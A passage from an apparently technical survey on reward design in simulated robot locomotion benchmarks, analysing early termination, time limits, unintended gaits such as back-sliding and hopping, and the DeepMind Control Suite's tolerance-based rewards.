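How often training gets stuck in standing also depends on what the policy's actions control. In the usual tasks the policy sets torques, so standing takes constant correction. Reda and colleagues also tried policies that output target angles for the joints, with a simple controller that pulls each joint towards its target like a spring. Such a policy can stand by outputting the same angles at every step, and training got stuck in standing more often, especially with the two-legged walker. They avoided this by starting the early episodes from a wider range of poses and returning to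 the usual starting pose once the walker had learned a basic gait.

### Ending an episode is itself a reward

Early termination influences behaviour even without a bonus, because the agent receives no reward after an episode ends. Whether the agent gains or loses by this depends on the rewards it would otherwise have collected.

The rllab walker has no survival bonus, but a walker moving at 1 metre per second receives about 1 per step and loses that future reward if it falls. With γ = 0.99, the loss is about 100, the same as losing a survival bonus of 1 per step. A walker that has not yet learned to move has no such reward to protect. If it only twitches on the spot, the action penalty makes its reward slightly negative, and falling prevents further penalties by ending the episode.

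When most rewards are negative, an agent can do better by ending the episode as soon as possible, like the agent in Irpan's example that walked out of the room. One of rllab's simpler tasks, in which a cart has to swing up a hanging pole, is designed to prevent this. The reward is the cosine of the pole's angle, which is −1 when the pole hangs down and 1 when it stands upright, and the episode ends if the cart goes more than 3 units from the centre. An agent that hasn't learned to swing the pole up could avoid further negative rewards by driving off the track, so the designers added a penalty of 100 for doing so. Letting the pole hang for all 500 steps gives a total reward of −99.3 after discounting, so the penalty is just large enough to make driving off the worse choice.

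Ending an episode after a fall saves computing time and makes learning more stable, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' stories about surprising results. If the episode continued after a robot had walked well for ten seconds and fallen, the robot might thrash on the ground and be penalized for the effort. A learning algorithm judges each action by the rewards that follow it, so those penalties would lower the estimated value of the good steps before the fall.

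But the designer then has to define what counts as a fall, and the definition limits which movements the agent can learn. The Hopper must stay within 11 degrees of upright, so it can't lean far into a fast hop. The Humanoid has a height range but no tilt limit. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the Farama Foundation's note on version 5 of the tasks, tells users who bring in their own robots to set the height range to suit the robot's body.

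No single range of allowed heights suits every task. *Embrace Collisions* (2025) trained a humanoid on motions that included crawling and lying down, which the usual limits on height and tilt would treat as falls. Episodes instead ended when the robot strayed too far from the motion it was supposed to follow. At the moment when it should have reached a given pose, its body had to be within half a metre of the right place, and a similar check applied to its orientation.

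### When a time limit looks like a fall

An episode can also end simply because time runs out. Many learning programs used to treat this like a fall. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed that doing so corrupts the estimates that agents learn from.

Most of these algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. They learn it one step at a time. After moving from one state to the next, the program nudges its estimate for the first state towards a target:

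target = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

Bootstrapping uses one estimate to help correct another. If the agent has fallen, no more reward will come, so the target is just the last reward.

If a walker earns a steady reward of 2 per step and γ = 0.99, the true value of being in mid-stride is 200, provided the walk can go on forever. In the middle of an episode, the target for that pose is 2 + 0.99 × 200 = 200. At step 1,000, a program that treats the time limit as a fall uses a target of 2. The pose is the same in both cases and the agent does not observe the time, so its value estimate settles between the two targets. If the pose is equally likely to occur at any step, the estimate is about 182, or about 150 with episodes of 300 steps.

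The error does harm because it grows as the agent improves, whereas lowering every estimate by the same proportion would do little harm. An agent that always falls early never reaches the time limit, while one that walks well reaches it in every episode. Pardo and colleagues saw this on Walker2d and Humanoid, where the standard version of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, often kept pace with a corrected version at first and then levelled off.

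The right correction depends on whether the task really lasts a fixed time. If it does, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the observations on 19 Gym tasks, ran each with ten random seeds, and got higher and steadier scores on many of them. Without discounting, the agent that couldn't observe the remaining time often failed badly, because the future return from the same pose could range from almost nothing to a whole episode's total. On the Hopper, one such agent learned to stay in place and collect the survival bonus.

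The Hopper with a clock, trained on episodes of 300 steps, hopped efficiently and then threw itself forward just before time ran out, in what the paper calls a "photo finish". It would have fallen a moment later. This is correct behaviour if the task is to maximise reward over 300 steps, and benchmark scores do count reward over a fixed number of steps. Someone who wants a robot that keeps hopping would consider it a fault.

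For that second goal, Pardo and colleagues kept the time limit in training but stopped treating it as an ending. At the last step, the program still adds the estimated value of the next state to the target, as if the episode would continue, and it omits that term only after a fall. A Hopper trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. On the Hopper and Walker2d, agents trained with this correction on 300-step episodes clearly outperformed standard agents, including some trained on the full 1,000 steps.

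Reda and colleagues later got similar results with TD3. The gains were largest for the Ant and the HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily than the other robots. Gym's successor now calls a fall a "termination" and running out of time a "truncation", as an older edition of the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page explains, but a learning program still has to use the distinction correctly.

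### A humanoid that moved without its feet

The fall rule can also hide behavior that a reward function would encourage without it. Sumeet Batra and colleagues found this when they turned the rule off for a simulated humanoid.

*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces an algorithm that builds a collection of different policies and tries to make each of them perform well. For walking robots, it sorts the policies by the share of time that each foot touches the ground. In one of the humanoid's jumping gaits, for example, the left foot was down 30% of the time and the right foot 22%.

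The usual height limit ended every episode in which the humanoid's torso sank too low, so the group removed the limit to see what the humanoid would do closer to the ground. In the account the group gave to Dharna and colleagues, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, "kind of like it's gliding on the ground". Both feet had a contact share near zero, which had seemed impossible because a walking humanoid has to put its feet down.

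Dharna and colleagues classify the story as a weakness in the environment, alongside cases in which agents exploited errors in a physics simulator, but nothing in the account points to a physics error. The humanoid did the task, which was to move forward. The height limit had required it to do so on two feet, but the reward for forward speed did not include that requirement.

The account doesn't give the glide's speed, so it may well have been slower than walking. The algorithm was also searching for unusual patterns of foot contact, and would have kept a slow glide because nothing else in its collection used the feet so little. An algorithm that searched only for the highest return might never have settled on it.

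## Unintended gaits under forward-speed rewards, from 2017

Gym's HalfCheetah episodes don't end when the cheetah falls, so it can land on its back and keep collecting reward as long as it moves forward. *GEP-PG* (2018) gives the return as the forward speed minus 0.1 times the squared size of the action, summed over 1,000 steps. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* describes the goal of all such locomotion tasks as moving forward as quickly as possible, and neither this goal nor the return formula requires the cheetah to stay on its feet.

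### Speed adds up to distance

Gym calculates forward speed from how far the body moved during a step. If x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the body's positions and Δt is the length of a step, the speed rewards over n steps add up to

(x₁ − x₀)/Δt + (x₂ − x₁)/Δt + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)/Δt = (xₙ − x₀)/Δt

The intermediate positions cancel, as the potentials did in the proof by Ng, Harada and Russell, leaving the distance from start to finish divided by a constant. In an episode of fixed length, all gaits that cover the same distance therefore get the same total speed reward.

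A HalfCheetah step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a 1,000-step episode lasts 50 seconds and each metre is worth 20 points. A robot that covers 100 metres gets 2,000 points whether it runs, hops or slides on its back. It gets the same total if it sprints the distance and then lies still for the rest of the episode.

The control cost can separate two gaits, but only by favouring the one that takes less effort. Running all six motors at full strength reduces the reward by 0.6 per step, or 600 points per episode, which cancels the reward for 30 metres of progress. Suppose a runner and a slider both cover 100 metres, and the squared torques add up to 3 per step for the runner and 1 for the slider. The slider then scores 1,900 points and the runner 1,700.

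Discounting also doesn't distinguish between two gaits with the same steady speed. It gives early progress more weight, but both gaits earn the same reward at every step.

A published score can also be converted back into a distance. Mania and colleagues list a score of about 11,500 on HalfCheetah for SAC, a learning algorithm from 2018. That robot covered between 575 and 605 metres, depending on its effort, and the score contains no other information about how it moved. Their own best Walker2d policy averaged 11,389 points, which requires covering at least 83 metres in eight seconds. The robot can't have been walking, because this is close to the average speed of the men's 100-metre world record.

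A forward-speed reward scores two gaits equally only if they are equally fast. Training favours the faster gait, so an odd one can survive either because the body has no faster gait or because the agent hasn't found one. The first case is reward misdesign if the designer cares about gait, and the second is a local optimum.

We can only judge whether an unintended gait is optimal by comparing scores, and Mania and colleagues point out that nobody knows the highest achievable reward on these tasks. A single higher-scoring policy would show that a gait isn't the best available, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the gait is optimal.

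### On its back

Irpan shows a trained HalfCheetah that moves forward while lying on its back, and offers a guess at how it learned to do this. Early in training, falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so the policy learned to fall. It then learned to flip the body over with one strong push, which earned slightly more. Once it was flipping in every episode, learning to move on its back was easier than learning to get up and run.

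Each stage in this explanation improves slightly on the one before, which is how an agent reaches a local optimum. Consistent with this, *GEP-PG* found that a cheetah running too fast might fall, and that its return then dropped suddenly, so a cheetah lying on the ground normally earns much less reward. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) treats being upside down as an irreversible state for this robot. If that is right, the agent's mistake was flipping over, and sliding along is a sensible response to being on its back.

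The outcome probably also depends on luck. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves differed so much that they could have come from two different algorithms. They did not report which gaits produced which curves, so it is unclear whether the cheetah ended up on its back in any of the low-scoring runs. HalfCheetah was the task least affected by the seed under Mania and colleagues' random search, so the large differences between seeds come at least partly from the learning algorithm.

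The reward is still partly at fault if the designer wanted a running gait, because it favors running over sliding only when running is faster or incurs a smaller control penalty.

### Curled up and flailing

Henderson and colleagues found a clearer local optimum in Swimmer, a jointed body rewarded for moving forward through a water-like fluid. It can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without really swimming. The learning curve rises as it would in a successful run, and the fault became obvious only when they watched the policy on video. They recommend publishing such videos alongside returns.

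Mania and colleagues later scored 365 on the same task, so much better behaviour was possible. A Swimmer step lasts 0.04 seconds, which makes each metre worth 25 points. In 40 seconds, flailing therefore covers about 5 metres, while the better policy covers nearly 15.

The flailing score also happens to match a threshold that Mania and colleagues used to compare algorithms. They counted the simulator steps that three methods needed to reach 128.25 points on Swimmer. Their own method took 60,000 and the slowest took 4.59 million. A method could reach that score by flailing, without learning to swim, although nothing indicates that any of the three did. Another of their comparisons used a threshold of 325, far above what flailing earns.

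### Humanoids that hop, swirl and walk backwards

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained Gym's Humanoid with a method that Mania and colleagues later simplified into their random search. The method randomly changes the weights of a neural network instead of a table. On 1,440 processor cores, it reached 6,000 points in about 10 minutes.

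Some of the resulting humanoids walked sideways or backwards. This is possible because "forward" in the reward means a fixed direction in the simulated world, and the formula has no term for which way the figure faces. A humanoid walking backwards in that direction receives as much reward per metre as one walking face-first.

Salimans and colleagues never saw these gaits with TRPO, a standard algorithm that explores by adding randomness to individual actions. They took the variety as a sign that their method explores differently, which they counted as an advantage. The difference also shows that the reward leaves much of the gait unspecified, because the choice of algorithm affected which way the humanoid faced even when the body and task were the same.

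Mania and colleagues saw even more variety when they trained the Humanoid with 100 random seeds. Besides the one-legged hoppers, some walked backwards and others moved in a swirling motion. Each policy was only a table of numbers, so odd gaits don't require a complicated network.

They found these gaits on the seeds where training was slower, and discuss them together with local optima. Local optima probably do explain most of them. A body with human-like knees and hips should be able to run faster facing forward than sideways or on one leg, and the reward keeps increasing with speed. But a seed that trains slowly can still reach a high final score, and neither group published scores for the individual gaits.

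The usual target of 6,000 points requires only a slow walk, and walking sideways might well be fast enough. Researchers who stop at that score don't find out whether the gait would have held the agent back later.

### A HalfCheetah that may have broken the simulator

Nathan Lambert recounts another HalfCheetah case in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay on unintended behaviour in reinforcement learning. He and his collaborators used model-based learning, in which an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do. They also optimised the learning algorithm's settings. A video of the resulting cheetah spread widely on Twitter and was added to DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples.

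Lambert calls the behaviour "quite a flashy solution" and presents it as simulator exploitation, which would put it in the same category as the creatures in Sims's experiments that hit themselves with paddles. But Lambert's essay doesn't identify an error in the physics, and his definition of exploitation covers any solution with unintended behaviour, including a strange but physically sound way of moving.

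One test would be to run the same policy with a smaller simulation step. If the speed came from a numerical error, most of that speed should disappear. A slowdown would not be conclusive, though, because a policy that depends on precise timing can fail after any change to the physics. Without such a test, the case could be a simulator exploit or a very fast gait that nobody wanted.

### Changing the ground instead of the reward

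In 2017, Heess and colleagues proposed discouraging odd gaits by varying the terrain, with the reward nearly unchanged. They suspected that these gaits are a kind of overfitting, working in one particular setting and failing elsewhere. Many odd gaits succeed on flat ground, but varied ground should widen the performance gap between them and robust gaits.

Obstacles can separate gaits that earn the same reward on flat ground. A slider and a runner may both cover 100 metres on a flat track, but with a hurdle at 10 metres, the slider stops there and the runner jumps over it. The slider then earns a tenth as much under the same reward formula.

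They tested the idea on three bodies. In the rewards below, v is forward speed, A is the sum of the squared actions, and u measures how upright the torso is, from 1 (upright) to −1 (upside down).

| Body | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Planar Walker (6 motors) | 10v + 0.5u − 0.1A − the difference between the torso's height above the feet and 1.2 m − 10 if that height is below 0.3 m |
| Quadruped (8 motors) | v + 0.05u − 0.01A |
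| Humanoid (21 motors) | v, usually capped at 4 m/s, + 0.02 − 0.02A − small penalties for speed and for leaving the centre of the track |

For each body, the reward stayed the same on every type of terrain. The rewards differed between bodies because Heess and colleagues adapted them from earlier ones, not because they tuned them to produce particular skills.

These rewards are simple, but some of them constrain posture. A walker lying on its back loses more per step than it earns by moving at 1 metre per second. An upside-down quadruped loses only as much as it would by slowing by 0.1 metres per second. The humanoid's survival bonus is worth as much as moving at 0.02 metres per second, compared with 4 metres per second in Gym's Humanoid, so the incentive to stand still is much weaker here.

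A program generated a new course for every episode. The obstacles included hurdles, gaps, ramps and hills, walls to walk around, and platforms to jump onto or crouch under. The agent sensed its own joints and the height of the terrain, up to 8 metres ahead for the walker.

The walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself, leap across gaps and crouch under platforms, with similar results across random seeds. The quadruped learned to climb some obstacles and go around others. The reward had no terms for jumping, crouching or turning. The agents learned these skills because they could not make progress without them.

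An agent can only learn to clear a hurdle if it sometimes clears one by chance, which almost never happens when all the hurdles are tall. Heess and colleagues found that the walker learned faster on courses where the hurdles gradually got higher than on courses that mixed high and low hurdles at random.

### What varied terrain left unsolved

To check for overfitting, Heess and colleagues trained walkers and quadrupeds on either flat ground or hurdles, then tested them under conditions new to both groups. They changed the friction, slope and motor strength, and added rubble. The hurdle-trained policies tended to be more robust, notably so in some cases.

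This test supports the claim about robustness, but it is weaker evidence about gaits, because it compared the returns of representative policies and a policy with a peculiar gait can still be robust. The walker's consistent behaviour may also be partly due to its reward, which has the strongest posture terms of the three, and to its body, which can't move or fall sideways.

The remedy worked less well for the humanoid. Heess and colleagues acknowledge that it tended to exploit redundancies in the task or get stuck in local optima, producing "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". The results depended on the algorithm, the exploration strategy, the reward, the rule for ending an episode and the network's initial weights. Even with identical settings, different seeds gave very different behaviour. Heess and colleagues got several agents on each terrain that performed well and looked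 good, but had to select them from others that did not.

Their account of this variation is the most useful evidence on causes in any of these studies. Some differences in behaviour coincided with differences in learning speed and final performance, which suggests local optima. Others didn't, which suggests alternative solutions that earned similar rewards. So the humanoid's odd gaits had at least two causes, and better learning algorithms would only help with local optima.

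Varied terrain can remove a gait only if that gait covers less ground on it. The flailing arms in the humanoid video, which *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning* describes as probably a local optimum, don't stop a figure from clearing a hurdle and may even help it balance. Facing backwards may not be much of a handicap either, because the humanoid's terrain measurements extend 5.6 metres along the track whichever way its head points. Unlike a robot with a camera in its head, it can walk backwards and still detect the next obstacle.

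Varying the environment during training can also produce odd gaits. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared HalfCheetahs trained in a fixed environment with others trained in environments whose properties varied. Under variation, the cheetahs leaned forward, could recover after falling on their faces, and kept their balance after violent leaps. In the more extreme settings, they also became stiffer, with a much shorter, twitching stride. The paper hypothesizes, based on videos, that leaning forward counteracts the harsher conditions. If this is right, the twitching gait handled changes in conditions better than the smoother one, but was further from how most people would want the cheetah to run.

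Heess and colleagues did not claim that varied environments would be sufficient. A direct test of their idea would train the same humanoid on flat ground and on obstacle courses, with the same reward and many seeds, and record the gait and return of every run. This would show how many odd gaits the terrain removes and whether runs with the remaining ones have lower returns.

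## How the DeepMind Control Suite builds its rewards, 2018

The DeepMind Control Suite was released six months after the work of Heess and colleagues, who changed the terrain but left the rewards mostly alone. It kept its runners on flat ground and standardised the rewards. Tassa and colleagues gave almost every task a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and an episode of 1,000 steps, so scores run from 0 to 1,000. The only exception is a family of textbook control problems with quadratic costs.

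Rewards in the DeepMind Control Suite are designed to be close to 1 near the goal. This lets researchers plot learning curves for different tasks on the same axis and average an algorithm's scores across tasks. Readers need to know the reward formula to interpret a score of 6,000 on Gym's Humanoid, but they can guess that 900 on a Control Suite task is a good score.

A perfect 1,000 is usually unattainable because the body needs time to reach the goal. The *dm_control* paper of 2020 says that any score below 800 is "sub-optimal". This is plausible for the easy tasks but less certain for the hard ones. To score 800 on the running task, the humanoid must average at least 7.6 metres per second, including the time it spends getting off the ground, and we can't tell from the reward's design whether this body can run that fast.

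### A fall does not end the episode

Control Suite tasks have no terminal states. A walker that falls stays on the floor, earning little, until it gets up or the episode's 1,000 steps run out. The walker, hopper and humanoid also start in random poses, so an agent often has to get up before it can do anything else. The hopper in ManiSkill, a library of robot tasks that re-implements part of the suite, starts each episode rotated by a random angle of up to half a turn in either direction.

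This removes the incentives that early termination created in Gym. An agent cannot end an episode to escape penalties, and it would gain nothing by doing so because the reward is never negative. An agent that falls loses only the reward it misses while it is down. However, training takes more computing time, since an untrained agent spends most of its early episodes on the floor.

The suite also handles time limits the way Pardo and colleagues recommended for tasks that continue indefinitely. With each reward, the environment returns a discount, which would be 0 after a true ending. The discount is still 1 at the time limit of 1,000 steps, so a learning program that uses it will not treat reaching the limit as a fall.

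For the discounted sum that stands in for the suite's average-reward objective, Tassa and colleagues write the discount factor as

γ = e^(−h/τ)

where h is the length of a step in seconds and τ is a time constant that sets how far ahead the agent looks. As τ grows, γ approaches 1, and the policies that are best for the discounted sum become the ones that are best for the average.

With a fixed discount factor γ, the agent's time horizon τ, in seconds, depends on the length of the step. The walker's steps last 0.025 seconds and the cheetah's 0.01 seconds, so with γ = 0.99, τ is about 2.5 seconds for the walker and 1 second for the cheetah. If the walker needs three seconds to get up, the first reward after that has about 30% of its full weight. For the cheetah, a reward three seconds away has about 5%.

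### The tolerance function

The suite builds most of its rewards from one function, called tolerance. It takes a measured quantity, such as the height of the torso, and returns 1 if the quantity is within a desired range and a smaller number if it is outside. OpenSim2Real, a robotics project with a copy of the function, describes it in its documentation as a "soft indicator function", since an ordinary indicator function returns 0 everywhere outside the range.

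The designer sets four parameters:

- The bounds are the lower and upper ends of the desired range, either of which can be infinite.
- The margin is a distance outside the bounds. If it is 0, the result is 0 everywhere outside them, which gives a sparse reward.
- The value at the margin is the result when the quantity is exactly one margin outside the bounds. It is 0.1 by default.
- The sigmoid type is the shape of the curve on the way down. The default is Gaussian, and the alternatives include linear and quadratic.

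ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common* contains an adapted version of the function with the formulas for several of these shapes. Let d be the distance outside the bounds divided by the margin, and m the value at the margin. The Gaussian is

exp(−½ (s × d)²), where s = √(−2 ln m)

which simplifies to m raised to the power d². The linear version is

1 − (1 − m) × d

and stays at 0 once this expression would become negative. The quadratic version replaces d with d².

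The walker's height term uses the Gaussian, with a lower bound of 1.2 metres, no upper bound, a margin of 0.6 metres and a value of 0.1 at the margin. A torso at 0.9 metres is 0.3 metres below the bound, so d = 0.5 and the term is 0.1^0.25, or 0.56. At 0.6 metres the term is 0.1, and at 0.3 metres it is less than 0.006.

The speed term in the run task is linear, with a lower bound of 8 metres per second, a margin of 4 and a value at the margin of 0.5. A speed of 2 metres per second is (8 − 2)/4 = 1.5 margins below the bound, so the term is 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25. It reaches 0 at a standstill, two margins below the bound. The term therefore equals the speed divided by 8, limited to between 0 and 1.

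The Gaussian is nearly flat both close to the bound and far from it. A torso 6 centimetres too low still gets 0.98, so the function tolerates small errors. Far from the bound, the reward is technically dense but can be useless as guidance. The humanoid's height term has a lower bound of 1.4 metres for the head and a margin of 0.35 metres. The term is 0.1 when the head is at 1.05 metres and 0.0001 when it is at 0.7 metres. An agent lying on the floor would have to learn from improvements far smaller than that.

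### Four rewards from the source code

This table gives the full rewards for the cheetah, hopper, walker and humanoid, based on the suite's published code. S is the speed divided by a target speed and limited to between 0 and 1, H is a height term, U measures how upright the torso is, and E is the average squared action over all the motors, which is 1 at full effort.

| Task | Target speed | Reward per step |
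|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 10 m/s | S |
| Hopper, hop | 2 m/s | H × S |
| Walker, walk or run | 1 or 8 m/s | (3H + U)/4 × (1 + 5S)/6 |
| Humanoid, walk or run | 1 or 10 m/s | H × U × (1 + 5S)/6 × (1 − E/5) |

The cheetah's reward is almost the same as in Gym. Both rise linearly with speed, but the suite's version has no control cost and stops growing at 10 metres per second.

For the hopper, H is 1 if the torso is between 0.6 and 2 metres above the foot, and 0 otherwise. The margin is zero, so heights just outside this range earn no partial credit.

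For the walker, H is the Gaussian height term from the worked example. U, the uprightness term, is (1 + the cosine of the torso's tilt)/2, which is 1 when the torso is vertical, 0.5 when it is horizontal and 0 when it is upside down. These two terms make up the whole reward on the stand task, with height counting three times as much as uprightness.

For the humanoid, H depends on the height of the head. U is 1 while the torso is within about 26 degrees of vertical, then falls as the torso tilts further, reaching 0 when it is upside down. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid* uses the same bounds and margins for both terms. The last factor is a control penalty that removes at most a fifth of the reward. The humanoid's stand task replaces the speed factor with one that decreases as the body drifts horizontally.

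The walker's stand task has no such factor. A walker that runs with its torso upright and high enough gets full marks for standing.

### What a motionless walker scores

A copy of the walker's model file on Hugging Face places the torso 1.3 metres high, above the 1.2 metres that the height term requires. If the walker stands straight and doesn't move, then H = 1, U = 1 and S = 0. The reward is (3 + 1)/4 × 1/6, or one sixth. Over 1,000 steps, that comes to about 167 points on the run task.

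It also gets 167 on the walk task and 1,000 on the stand task. A motionless humanoid with perfect posture gets between 133 and 167 on the run task, depending on how hard its motors work to keep it balanced. A motionless hopper gets nothing on the hop task, and a motionless cheetah gets nothing on the run task.

The sixth of the reward given for standing works like a survival bonus, but the agent earns it only while its posture is good. Standing earns the same reward as 1.6 metres per second of speed on the run task and 0.2 on the walk task. In Gym's Humanoid, the survival bonus is equivalent to 4 metres per second.

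A made-up example shows why that difference matters. A walker that has learned to stand tries a lunge. It moves at 2 metres per second for 20 steps, falls, and lies flat for 80 steps before it gets up again. Standing for those 100 steps would have earned 16.7. On the run task, the lunge earns 7.5 while the walker is moving and about 1.7 while it lies on the floor, for a total of 9.2, so the agent has an incentive to keep standing. On the walk task, 2 metres per second is above the target, and the same lunge earns 20 + 1.7 = 21.7. There, an attempt at moving can pay even if it ends in a fall. (This ignores discounting, which would favour the lunge a little more because its rewards come first.)

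### What multiplying does that averaging does not

A designer who wants both good posture and speed can multiply the two terms or average them. Both operations keep the result between 0 and 1, which Tassa and colleagues mention as a convenience of the tolerance function. But some behaviours rank very differently under multiplication than under averaging.

The next table gives the walker's scores on the run task under the suite's formula and under an average of the same two terms, weighted 1 for posture and 5 for speed. A walker on its back is assumed to have a horizontal torso 0.1 metres above the ground, so its posture term is 0.125.

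| Behaviour for the whole episode | Multiplied (the suite) | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Lies still on its back | 21 | 21 |
| Stands still | 167 | 167 |
| Slides on its back at 8 m/s | 125 | 854 |
| Runs upright at 4 m/s | 583 | 583 |
| Runs upright at 8 m/s | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two formulas agree in every row except the slide. Averaging lets speed make up for bad posture, so a walker that slides on its back at full speed scores higher than an upright runner at half speed. With multiplication, the slider can earn at most 125 points, less than it would get for standing still. Multiplication improves on HalfCheetah's reward in Gym, where the rewards for a slide and a run of the same length differ only in the penalty for effort.

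Multiplying also weakens the feedback from one factor when another is low. An extra metre per second earns an upright walker 104 points per episode, compared with 13 for a walker on its back. If one factor is 0, the others have no effect. On the hop task, a hopper lying on its side gets 0 until its torso is 0.6 metres above its foot and it is moving forward at the same time.

Tassa and colleagues softened this in places. The 1 in (1 + 5S) means that the walker and humanoid still get some reward for standing before they can move. The walker's posture term averages height and uprightness, so a walker on the floor earns more as soon as it tilts its torso towards vertical, even though its height term is practically 0. The drawback is that a walker lying flat gets 125 points on the stand task.

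The humanoid gets no such help, because its reward multiplies height (H) by uprightness (U). Sitting up raises U, but H stays so close to 0 that the reward barely changes. The humanoid is also much harder to control, with 21 motors to the walker's 6, so an agent needs more guidance than it does with the walker but gets less.

Multiplying reward terms makes the reward stricter with each term added. Two terms of 0.5 multiply to 0.25 and four to about 0.06, while their average stays at 0.5. The humanoid task in MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot*, a modified version of the suite's task, adds a third posture factor for pelvis height, with a target of about 0.84 metres. This rules out some odd postures, but the agent has to meet more conditions at once to earn much reward.

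### What no term mentions

None of the four rewards contains a term for the legs. The height and uprightness terms measure only the torso, and the speed term measures the whole body. A walker that hops on its left leg at 8 metres per second, with its torso high and upright, therefore gets the same full reward as one that runs on both legs. The walker and cheetah also have no control cost, so they are not penalised for thrashing as hard as their motors allow.

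The cheetah's reward doesn't include posture, so a cheetah running on its back at 10 metres per second would earn the full 1,000 points, minus those lost while speeding up. The hop task doesn't require hopping either, and a hopper that could slide along on its foot at 2 metres per second with its torso raised would get full marks.

On the walk task, the speed term gives its full value at any speed of 1 metre per second or more, so it does not distinguish walking from running. A walker that sprints at 5 metres per second gets the same speed score as one that walks at 1 metre per second.

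The cap on the speed term also affects how long an odd gait can last. In Gym, an agent that hops can still earn more by learning to run if running is faster. On the Control Suite's walk task, every gait above 1 metre per second earns the same speed reward. A hop that is only a local optimum in Gym can therefore be among the best policies here, and in that case neither longer training nor a better algorithm will remove it.

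The posture terms are also lenient. A runner whose torso is high enough loses less than 1% of its reward by leaning 20 degrees forward, and less than 4% by leaning 45 degrees. This is probably deliberate, and the small weight on uprightness avoids the trouble that Jeon and colleagues had with their upright-torso term.

Moving backwards isn't penalised, because the speed term cannot fall below 0. The reward for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle had the same asymmetry. A cheetah that spends half its time going forward at 2 metres per second and the other half going back at the same speed ends up where it started with 100 points, as much as it would get for a steady 1 metre per second. Going forward at 2 metres per second all the time would score twice as much, so rocking back and forth is at worst a local optimum. Gym's formula counts backward movement as negative, so it would give rocking nothing.

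The code measures the horizontal speed of the humanoid's centre of mass, so movement in any horizontal direction counts. Tassa and colleagues point out that the humanoid can solve the tasks in many styles, such as running backwards or sideways, and that this makes it easier for agents to explore local optima.

The designers' reasoning makes sense early in training. A humanoid that has barely learned to stand may stumble in any direction, and if only one direction counted, most stumbles would earn no reward. It would also have difficulty identifying the right direction, because its observations are mostly relative to its own body. Since the designers accept backward running, it isn't reward misdesign, at least with respect to heading, even though the same gait in Gym's Humanoid surprised the people who trained it.

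The formula rewards speed over the ground, not distance from the start, so a humanoid can get the full reward by walking around a small circle for 25 seconds. It is less clear whether the suite's designers also meant to allow this.

Later adaptations give some idea of what other people found lacking in these rewards. MotrixLab's humanoid has terms for heading and foot height, and the hopper in its *Single-Leg Hopping Robot* has terms for the knee and ground contact. A set of extra tasks for the suite's cheetah, also on Hugging Face, uses tolerance terms to make the same body flip, stand up or lie with its feet in the air. The original run task would neither reward nor penalize lying that way.

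### How the designers looked for cheats

Tassa and colleagues knew that such rewards can be flawed. They write that it is surprisingly easy to create a task much easier or harder than intended, or a task that agents can solve with a completely different strategy, which they call a "cheat".

The suite's developers tested the tasks with learning agents, including DDPG, introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, and A3C, another standard algorithm of the time. They revised each task until they were satisfied that the physics was sound and that at least one agent solved it correctly. Tasks that some agent could solve went into the benchmarking set, and the others went into a separate set of extras.

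This was more testing than most benchmark rewards had received. *The dm_control paper* also describes an interactive viewer for watching a policy and examining what happens when an agent finds a physics "exploit". Watching is essential because no one could have discovered Henderson's flailing Swimmer from its score alone.

The check is better at finding faults in the physics than in the reward. A body that shoots into the air or vibrates across the floor is obviously wrong, but someone has to decide whether a walker with a limp has solved the task "correctly". The standard was whether the designers were satisfied, and people who want to know whether an algorithm can learn to walk at all will probably accept gaits that an animator or a robot builder would reject.

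Requiring one agent to solve the task correctly ensures that good behaviour is possible and that an algorithm can find it, but not that bad behaviour scores lower. A task would still meet the requirement if a walker strode in nine runs and hopped in the tenth for the same return.

Designers can also miss rare behaviours by chance. If an agent finds an exploit in one run out of twenty, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten independent runs will produce it. Running more algorithms helps only if they explore differently, and DDPG and A3C both explore by adding randomness to individual actions. A search that changes the whole policy for an episode, like the one Salimans and colleagues used, might have found gaits on the suite's walker that the designers' agents missed.

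On a hard task, the test may miss loopholes in the reward that appear only at high scores. If the best available agent scores 300, the designers won't see a loophole that only helps agents scoring 700 or more.

A simpler check, which needs no agent, is to describe a few behaviours, such as standing still or sliding at full speed, and calculate their returns by hand, as in the table above. Knox and colleagues' comparison of two trajectories is one example. This method would have shown immediately that the walker's reward is the same whether the walker uses one leg or two. Learning agents are useful for finding behaviours that nobody has thought of, which hand calculation can't reveal.

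### Where the shaping is visible

Users of both Gym and the Control Suite have to read each task's formula to find out what it rewards, but the Control Suite's formulas are written in common terms. Someone who knows the tolerance function can tell from a lower bound of 1.2 and a margin of 0.6 what height counts as standing and how quickly the reward falls off below that height. The margin provides the shaping, so setting it to 0 leaves only the condition for full reward.

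The cartpole, a cart with a pole hinged to it, has dense and sparse versions of both its balancing and swing-up tasks. The acrobot, a two-link pendulum, has dense and sparse versions of its swing-up task. The body and goal are the same within each pair, so a difference in results comes from the reward. The walker, cheetah, hopper and humanoid have the most complicated rewards but no sparse versions, so measuring the effect of their shaping requires writing a new task.

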